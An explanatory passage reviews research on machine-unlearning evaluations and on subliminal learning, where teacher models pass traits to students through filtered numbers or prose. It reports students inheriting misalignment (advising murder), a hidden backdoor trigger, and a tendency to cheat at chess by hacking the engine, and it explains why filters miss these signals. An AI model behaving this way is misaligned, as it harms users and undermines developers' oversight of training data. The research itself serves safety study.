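- The filler is the same for all three: 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page.

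Hu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SCRUB. NPO trains the model to disfavour the forget answers. SCRUB trains it to diverge from the original model on the forget set and to match it elsewhere. The score is the fraction of words in the original model's answer that reappear, in the same order, in the new answer.

| Dataset and method | Before relearning | Close text | Middle text | Filler |
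|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
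| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

The close text raised the score by 0.15 on average, the middle text by 0.08 and the filler by 0.02. All three RWKU scores fell with filler, although Hu and colleagues write that relearning improved the score in every case. In one case, text about car brands brought back slightly more than text about celebrities.

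The score is also a poor measure of knowledge because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Unlearned models often produce gibberish, and a model that goes back to writing ordinary sentences will share more words with the original answer even if its facts are wrong. Training on lorem ipsum raised SCRUB's Harry Potter score from 0.183 to 0.300. Lorem ipsum contains no information about Harry Potter, so either some knowledge had survived or the model had become more coherent.

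BLUR's other main test has a similar weakness. It joins a question about the removed topic to a harmless one and checks how well the model answers the harmless half. For Harry Potter, gradient ascent scored 0.311 on harmless questions alone and 0.142 on the joined ones. Hu and colleagues interpret the drop as damage from unlearning, but they don't report the original model's score on the joined questions. An undamaged model might also say less about each question when given two at once.

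### Surviving knowledge or new teaching

The close text raises a more basic difficulty because a passage can help with a question without stating the answer. It may supply the names and vocabulary of the subject, or narrow down which options are plausible. A model wrote most of this text, and it may also tend strongly to include certain kinds of details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the Harry Potter test questions and the passages on wizards and magic, so the same tendency could have shaped both. A rise in the score might then mean that the tested model learned something new during the test.

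To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the same extra training to a control model that never had the knowledge and measure how much it improves. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 30% to 62% after relearning, and the control rises from 30% to 58% on the same text. The text then accounts for 28 of the 32 points, and only 4 points suggest surviving knowledge. On a test of 400 questions, a 4-point difference could easily be chance. Without the control, the full 32-point rise would look like a failure of the unlearning method.

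BLUR includes no such control. One is hard to get for real topics because someone has to pretrain a model without the topic, as researchers have done by filtering biology data. TOFU already has the control, since its reference model never saw the forget set. But Hu and colleagues left TOFU out of the relearning test because they found it hard to rank texts by how closely related they were to invented people.

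*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes the same objection to a wider set of tests, some of which put so much new information into the model that they reteach it. The paper also found that results varied considerably between tasks, so a method could look better or worse than it is. It recommends that evaluators add as little information as possible.

Deeb and Roger had already proposed a design that deals with much of the problem, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They divided the facts to be removed into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess one group from the other. After unlearning both, they retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. Since the retraining text doesn't help with the held-out facts, any recovery should come from knowledge still in the weights. For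 facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which is much stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than BLUR's scores.

The design depends on the two groups being independent, and they may not be if one model writes both. TOFU's reference model was trained on one group of fictitious authors that GPT-4 invented, and it gave correct details in 24% of its answers about another group. In a held-out-facts test on the same data, those guesses would look like recovered knowledge. A developer who has one model write both groups therefore still needs the control, or needs facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays drawn at random.

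### Retraining on harmless data

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ran a check that is less likely to teach the model the answers. They made models unlearn four real topics together: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then retrained each model on the retain set used during unlearning, which covers neighbouring and unrelated subjects but is meant to exclude the 100 removed facts.

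The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the training variants of each question and Gemini 3 Pro to write the test variants, so that a model couldn't succeed by learning one writer's style. This doesn't entirely remove a generator's influence, because Gemini also picked the facts, which ChatGPT and the researchers then checked.

The results depended heavily on the form of the questions. When the forget set contained only direct questions about the Challenger disaster, the model seemed to retain just 4% of the facts after RMU when tested with further direct questions. Adding test questions that run in reverse or require a step of reasoning revealed that it retained all of them. RMU's effect was also tied to the capitalised word "Challenger". The model produced gibberish for ten harmless questions containing that word, including one about the Dodge car, but gave plausible answers when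 the researchers wrote it in lower case.

The retraining check used a broader forget set and counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in response to any wording of any question. The table shows how many of 100 facts each model revealed before and after retraining. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn and JensUn++, the team's methods, train the model to give a fixed refusal.

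| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 95 | 88 | 89 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 38 → 62 | 36 → 53 | 53 → 57 |
| NPO | 35 → 51 | 62 → 54 | 43 → 39 |
| PDU | 62 → 66 | 64 → 71 | 38 → 62 |
| JensUn | 8 → 18 | 20 → 45 | 4 → 20 |
| JensUn++ | 8 → 11 | 0 → 23 | 10 → 12 |

Retraining brought facts back in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions involved NPO, so extra training can also make knowledge harder to recover. The most likely explanation for most of the rises is that the knowledge survived unlearning, since the retraining text should not have contained the answers. But the models may have guessed some answers. The retain set includes facts about the shuttle Challenger, which might narrow down an answer about the disaster, and one lucky guess among dozens of wordings is enough for a fact to count. Peleg and colleagues couldn't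 measure how much guessing contributed because they had no model that had never read about these events.

On all three models, JensUn++ did best after retraining, but its result on Ministral shows why a developer should test again after retraining. Before retraining, the model revealed none of the 100 facts, however the questions were worded. Afterwards it revealed 23 of them.

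## Traits that pass through number sequences

The leakage described so far is visible in the text, as with the birth years that GPT-4 gave its invented authors. But a generator can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, and even careful reading may not reveal this. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this with lists of numbers in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

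### The owl experiment

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message, tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the owl prompt. This copy is the student.
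5. They ask the student in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal.

A control student goes through the same training, but on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student based on GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. The rise therefore doesn't come from training on just any list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code instead of numbers.

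"Preference" here means only how often a model names something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the earlier studies used teachers that favoured the trait, so their results don't show whether a student acquires the teacher's liking for owls or just a tendency to mention them. A teacher that disliked owls would help separate the two.

The trait can also be a bias that affects test scores. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models, with shifts from below 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Such a bias could change a target's score on WMDP's four-choice questions without changing its knowledge of biology.

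Cloud and colleagues then tested a more serious trait, misalignment. The teacher model gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, and the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still became more likely to give harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Misalignment also passed through step-by-step reasoning about problems, even though the researchers had kept only examples that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

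Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. After training on 40,000 unrelated examples from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt, a student gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of 300 test prompts, compared with 2.0% for the control student.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that the filter had missed something. Cloud and colleagues had looked for hidden references by reading many examples themselves and by asking language models to identify the trait from the data, but neither method worked reliably. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't match them to traits better than chance.

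Changing the student is a better way to test whether the numbers contain a veiled reference to owls. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the preference to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained such a reference, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of an earlier training run. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires a shared base model.

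### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared base. The argument is easiest to follow with a squared loss.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is a small change. Choose any set of inputs and put all of a model's outputs on them into one vector, $f(\theta)$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly from $\theta_0$. For small $d$, the teacher's outputs are

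$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to match them by reducing

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$$

At the start, the gradient of this loss is approximately $-J^{\top}Jd$. Gradient descent goes against the gradient, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J d$$

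Taking the inner product with the teacher's change gives

$$\langle \Delta\theta,\, d\rangle \approx \eta\, d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only if $Jd = 0$, which means the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs. The argument holds for any inputs, including questions about owls, lists of numbers or random noise.

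A student can move towards its teacher's weights without acquiring the teacher's trait. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, its number output is $w_1 + 0.5w_2$, and its liking for owls is $w_2 - 0.6w_1$. A teacher that raises both weights by 0.1 increases its liking for owls by 0.04. The student's step is $\eta \times (0.15,\ 0.075)$, which points in broadly the same direction but reduces its liking for owls by $0.015\eta$. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, so that $d = -\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. The student's step then changes that loss by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert Jd\rVert^2$, which is never positive.

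The result gives the direction of a step but not its size, and $\lVert Jd\rVert^2$ may be tiny. It also covers only one small step, while real training takes many, and $J$ changes as the weights move. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the student's updates stayed aligned with the trait throughout training, but that work measured the alignment and did not prove that it always holds. The argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's then comes from the difference between their base models.

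The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so $d$ is zero. It fits a fine-tuned teacher much better.

Experiments on a small image classifier show that shared initial weights are sufficient for transfer but not always necessary. Cloud and colleagues trained a student to match a teacher's outputs on inputs that weren't handwritten digits, using only outputs unrelated to the digit classes, and the student still learned to recognise digits. Brockers and colleagues repeated this with parts of the student reset to new random weights. With enough of these unrelated outputs to match, the student still learned to recognise digits when all its hidden layers were reset, and even when its architecture differed from the teacher's. But when they reset the layer that converts the hidden representation into a digit, accuracy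 stayed at chance. The student never trains that layer, so it works only if it already matches the teacher's.

Brockers and colleagues conclude that matching output layers matter more than matching hidden layers. Their network has separate output layers for digits and for meaningless signals. A language model uses the same output layer to write "owl" and "087", so it is unclear how far the finding applies to language models.

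### The dispute over what the student learns

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an early explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They argued that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing certain numbers, such as "087", and that training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl" in turn. But Simon Schrodi and colleagues later excluded such linked tokens and still found transfer. They traced most of the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next numbers. This finding shows where the signal is in the data, but doesn't explain how it becomes a preference.

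In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose that the student learns a *steering vector*, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when someone adds it to the activations. They measured a model's average activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral one, and took the difference as the teacher's vector. They then intervened on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B:

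- When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher as it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.
- When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students did acquire the preference.
- Training shifted the student's own activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing the shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait.

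These interventions are good causal evidence, although the last one leaves up to half of the student's behaviour unexplained. The account also covers the prompted teacher, which the theorem leaves out, because adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing a set of weights. It also helps predict which traits will pass. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, the vector had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences passed to a student. Finally, the account suggests that transfer between model families is hard because each model represents "owl" in its own way. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

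Another explanation concerns the method of training. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it trains only 64,000. With so few trainable weights, the student may not be able to copy the teacher's number habits exactly. It might instead learn a broader shift that roughly reproduces them and also transfers the preference.

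In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that this transfer is an artifact of fine-tuning with LoRA. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, animal preferences transferred weakly at very low and very high LoRA ranks. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, eagles and wolves. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight.

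The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt at rank 32 named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested under the same prompt, but only 12.9% of the time when the prompt was left empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Whatever the mechanism, a developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss most of the effect.

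Contrary to an earlier claim, transfer doesn't require LoRA, although low-rank LoRA needs much less data. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, noticed that earlier studies had compared ranks at a single learning rate, although low ranks need a higher one. Feng used the same Qwen model and tuned the learning rate for each rank. Models trained at low ranks then acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with that many examples but succeeded with more, up to a million.

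Blank and colleagues had also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer in a small model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which rules out both requirements.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked why an animal prompt changes the numbers a model writes. The cause might be a connection in meaning, such as a cat prompt producing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or it might be accidental structure in the weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma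 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports accidental structure, though the noise might also have made the models easier to shift in general.

This result is compatible with the steering-vector explanation, because Blank and colleagues also think that a vector's effect on numbers is mostly arbitrary. The two groups disagree about what students of prompted teachers learn. Hadley and Gultepe found a clear steering vector in students whose teachers they had steered with one, but none in students of prompted teachers. The two groups used different models. Hadley and Gultepe also looked for a match with a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the teacher's system prompt, so part of the conflict may come from measuring different directions. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly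 on numbers from prompted teachers.

### Students with a different base model

Tang and colleagues tested whether a teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to pass between them. They used small open models whose pretraining runs are known to differ in initialisation (the random weights at the start), data order or corpus. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, then trained students on numbers that teacher generated, under many combinations of settings. They trained control students on numbers from an untuned model.

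The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and those students' median gain over their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
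| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initialisation, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of the shared properties is strictly necessary. It was usually far weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. When Pythia models differed in both initialisation and data order, 81% of the students failed. The other 5,010 succeeded, which is more than chance can explain, since randomly relabelling students and controls would rarely produce more than 586 successes. A few effects were also large, and one student in that group gained 61.1 points. The largest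 gains between Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

Sharing an initialisation helped a lot in Pythia but hardly at all in OLMo once the corpus differed. These results don't necessarily contradict the failures Cloud and colleagues reported. Some of their comparisons between models had as few as five runs, which could easily miss a gain of two or three points.

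Transfer between two models can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Tang and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of Pythia's pretraining and used each as both teacher and student. One checkpoint from the middle of training passed its preference to later checkpoints better than to itself. So a developer who finds that a generator's data transfers nothing to a copy of the generator can't assume that the data is safe for other models.

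The results above come from students trained on sampled tokens. When students trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those probabilities include the probability of the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. Tang and colleagues tested whether this explained the transfer, using a version of the method that includes only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. After they removed animal names from the training loss, transfer within one model fell sharply, and almost none remained from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer therefore came from direct information about animals, which filtering the text could not have removed.

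### What the numbers carry

To test whether number frequencies alone carry the preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing random numbers at those frequencies. Each number in the new lists was independent of the prompt and of the numbers around it. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

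This differs from earlier results on larger chat models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1 nano's numbers across all its replies, the frequencies stayed the same but most of the transfer disappeared. The signal seems to be partly in how often the teacher produces each number and partly in how it arranges them, with the balance depending on the model. A developer can't count on shuffling or reformatting the data to remove the signal.

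Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced a similar effect without a teacher. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on uniformly random numbers but left 27% of them out of the loss, choosing those they calculated would push the model away from naming elephants. The model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out a random 27% had almost no effect. The results are preliminary, but they show that selecting data can install a preference even if the data's source lacks it. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even between models that differed only in their random seed.

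### Choosing a generator for removal data

In VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning*, Cloud recommended using a teacher and student from different model families, or at least with different base models, as a simple precaution. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this greatly reduces the risk for sampled text but doesn't eliminate it. Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families, though it was noisier.

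The precaution conflicts with the advice to have the target model write its own forget set, because the writer and the target then have the same weights. An unmodified target has no new trait to pass to itself, but a jailbreak prompt or a persona changes how it writes, much as the owl prompt did.

The risk applies most directly to a retain set that the target learns to predict. Gradient ascent on a forget set reverses the sign of the step, so by the same algebra, the target should move away from the generator's traits. These experiments did not test this prediction, because they trained students only to imitate a teacher, not to unlearn its text.

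### More data makes the trait clearer

Dong and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects transfer, using teachers with 16 different animal preferences. For each teacher, they checked whether the student's score rose more for the teacher's preferred animal than for any other candidate, relative to a control student. It did for 2 of the 16 teachers with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

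With little data, students often shifted towards a related or more prominent animal. Teachers that preferred other big cats produced students that favoured lions, and teachers that preferred dolphins produced students that favoured whales. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found the same kind of substitution, and also found that broad shifts came before specific ones during training. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related trait in the student.

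New examples increase transfer more than extra training on old ones. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of unique examples within a fixed total of 60,000 training rows, transfer rose with that number and then levelled off. Feng found that 10,000 examples repeated up to 40 times were less effective at high ranks than 25,800 examples used twice. This makes sense because each number is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so new draws give a better estimate of those probabilities than repeated draws, which contain the same noise each time.

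Harmful behaviour followed the same pattern. Students of the "evil" teacher gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the test prompts after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human judges found slightly higher rates. A developer who tried out the first 10,000 examples would have seen only about a quarter of the increase the full set produced.

A test can also miss a trait because of how it samples answers. In one of Feng's runs with full fine-tuning, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave the word "cat" was rising steadily. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, so the preference stayed hidden until "cat" became likely enough to be included.

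## Skills and agent behaviour that pass through filtered text

A one-line prompt can make a model say it loves owls, but capability removal deals with knowledge and skills that a model has to learn. The number experiments therefore leave open whether a generator can also pass those on through unrelated text. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested two skills, along with a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat. In every case of transfer, the teacher and student shared a base model.

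### Predicting a random neural network

To be sure the student didn't already have the skill, the researchers invented one. They set the 420 weights of a tiny neural network at random. The network turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four other numbers, and the skill is to predict its outputs. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. This model is the teacher.
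2. The teacher continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of general requests.
3. A filter discarded every prompt or reply that contained a digit or a word from the prompt used to teach the task.
4. A fresh copy of the same Qwen model, the student, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. The researchers also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from those probabilities.
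5. They tested the student on 3,000 new inputs.

The extra filter in step 4 guards against direct clues in the probabilities, like the word "bear" in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the same sum if every prediction were the average correct output. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Dubiński and colleagues averaged $R^2$ over the network's four outputs.

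| Predictor | $R^2$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Student trained on next-token probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Linear formula fitted to the teacher's examples | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Always the average | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 | 5.88 |

A model that has no information about the network can't do better on new inputs than guessing the average, so the score of 0.38 shows that information about the network passed through the word lists. The linear formula's score of 0.27 is a tougher comparison. A student could score above zero by learning only that one output tends to rise with one input, but beating 0.27 suggests that it also learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour.

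That second conclusion is weakly supported. The researchers ran the experiment on three random networks, and 0.38 is the best result. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 and 0.26 of their linear formulas, although both beat the formula on one output that it predicts badly.

The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student trained on the teacher's sampled text did no better than guessing the average. It did learn the answer format, as all its replies were four whole numbers, compared with 3 of 3,000 from the original model.

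Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, help explain why probabilities carry so much more. Take a simple teacher with $d$ weights $w$ that answers "yes" to an input $x$ with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. A student that sees $p$ can work backwards to

$$w\cdot x = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is one exact equation for the weights. With $d$ independent inputs, the student can solve for all of them, and it then knows the teacher's answer to every other question, including answers that the teacher had merely memorised. A plain "yes" reveals only that $w\cdot x$ is probably positive.

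Behrens and Zdeborová saw this with a small teacher network that had memorised random labels from three classes. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the items got about 50% of the remaining items right, while those trained only on the labels got about 30%, no better than chance. The comparison with Dubiński and colleagues' experiment is loose, because a large language model has far too many weights for an exact solution and their student never saw probabilities on the task itself.

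### Strengthening a skill the student already had

Letter counting gave a more worrying result, because sampled text was enough to pass on the skill. The task is to count how often a given letter occurs in 11 to 13 words. The original Qwen model got 27.3% right. Always giving the same number would score 9.1%, because the test has equal numbers of questions for each answer from 0 to 10.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on labelled examples until it reached 97.6%. The teacher then answered Alpaca instructions, and a filter removed prompts and answers with words related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of the filtered answers reached 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, reached 26.6%, so training on general answers doesn't explain the gain.

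The student did even better, at 59.8%, when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of both models, the layers that move information between positions in the text. They report no control student for this version. They don't know why the restriction helps, and they note that few developers would train a model this way.

The student had to learn a new function to predict the random network's outputs, whereas to count letters it probably only had to make better use of an unreliable ability it already had. This difference would explain why 11,000 ordinary answers improved letter counting while the student learned nothing about the network's outputs from a much larger set. But with only one task of each kind, other differences between the tasks could also be responsible.

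A test on a different model fits the same explanation. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its control. The researchers attribute the failure to the different base model, but Nemotron also had little skill to strengthen, since its starting score of 9.8% was close to guessing.

This matters for capability removal because unlearning often suppresses a capability without erasing it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about current methods in general, and Deeb and Roger's retraining test, described earlier, recovered most of the supposedly removed facts. If a suppressed skill responds to training as a weak one does, harmless text from a model that still has the skill could bring it back. The original, unedited model would be the riskiest source of such text,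 because it has the same base as the target and a developer might well use it to write a retain set or later training data.

This is an inference, since Dubiński and colleagues did not use unlearned models. A skill that an unlearning method has blocked may not behave like one that a model never learned well. A developer could test this by training one copy of an unlearned model on unrelated text from the original model, and a control copy on the same kind of text from the unlearned model.

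The results also limit Blank and colleagues' theory that the student learns a steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on each task and added it at one layer. On the random network, the vector matched the student's $R^2$ of 0.39. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counts from 11 to 15, outside the training range, the attention-only student got 11.1% right and the vector got none. The students had therefore learned something broader than this vector could reproduce, though vectors at several layers might do better.

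### A hidden trigger and cheating at chess

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then trained student models on the teachers' probabilities over 90,000 number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across individual students.

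The researchers had kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which probably strengthened the effect. With a different teacher, the backdoor also passed through sampled numbers, but this took 4.5 million lists. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

Other attempts to pass on a trigger have had different results. In a forum experiment, *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, the behaviour passed weakly to the student but without its trigger, so the student showed it all the time.

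In the chess experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat against a chess engine that it could beat only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on this teacher's probabilities over number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students, whose teachers were either unsteered or steered with random vectors of the same strength, tried to hack in at most 7.3%. The random vectors rule out the possibility that any strong disturbance to the teacher makes its students cheat. A Claude model judged the attempts, but the students of the teacher steered to cheat also won 43.2% of their games, which they couldn't have done honestly.

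### Preferences in ordinary prose

Retain sets and textbooks are prose, which offers many more ways to hint at a preference than a list of numbers does. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reduced this freedom by restricting the teacher to paraphrasing. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love a particular animal, reworded 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what remained.

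Students of the teacher that favoured dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than control students did. The gain for eagles was 11.1 points. The gains for wolves and elephants were each less than three points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

The meaning of the sentences hardly mattered. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Blank and colleagues also passed on a preference for tigers through paraphrases, using Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, so finding no transfer with one kind of data doesn't show that a pair of models is safe with another kind.

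Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the teacher more freedom and got transfer between model families. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered Alpaca's 52,000 prompts under instructions to be brief and to feel warmly about one of four subjects: the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or Stalin. The researchers then applied two filters:

- About 100 word patterns per subject removed direct and indirect references, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the UK.
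- GPT-5.1-mini rated each answer three times for any positive feeling towards the subject, and a single rating above zero was enough to discard it.

The remaining data looked like a set of short answers. After training on the Reagan set with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of replies when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. In a smaller test with 20,000 examples, the rate was 96% for Qwen3-14B and 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 6% for Gemma 4 12B. It was zero for control students in the same test.

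Transfer this strong between model families is hard to reconcile with the number experiments, so the text probably carried faint traces of meaning. A later check of the UK answers flagged "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a shopping list with "bin liners", among others. Each such phrase reveals little, but thousands of answers can contain many of them. Draganov and colleagues propose a similar explanation: different models learn the same associations between wording and subjects during pretraining.

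Their data mostly supports this. In a test with Catholicism, answers to open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such hints, transferred much more than answers to moderately open ones. The exception is that the data usually transferred less when the researchers used a steering vector to make the teacher express the sentiment openly and left out the filters.

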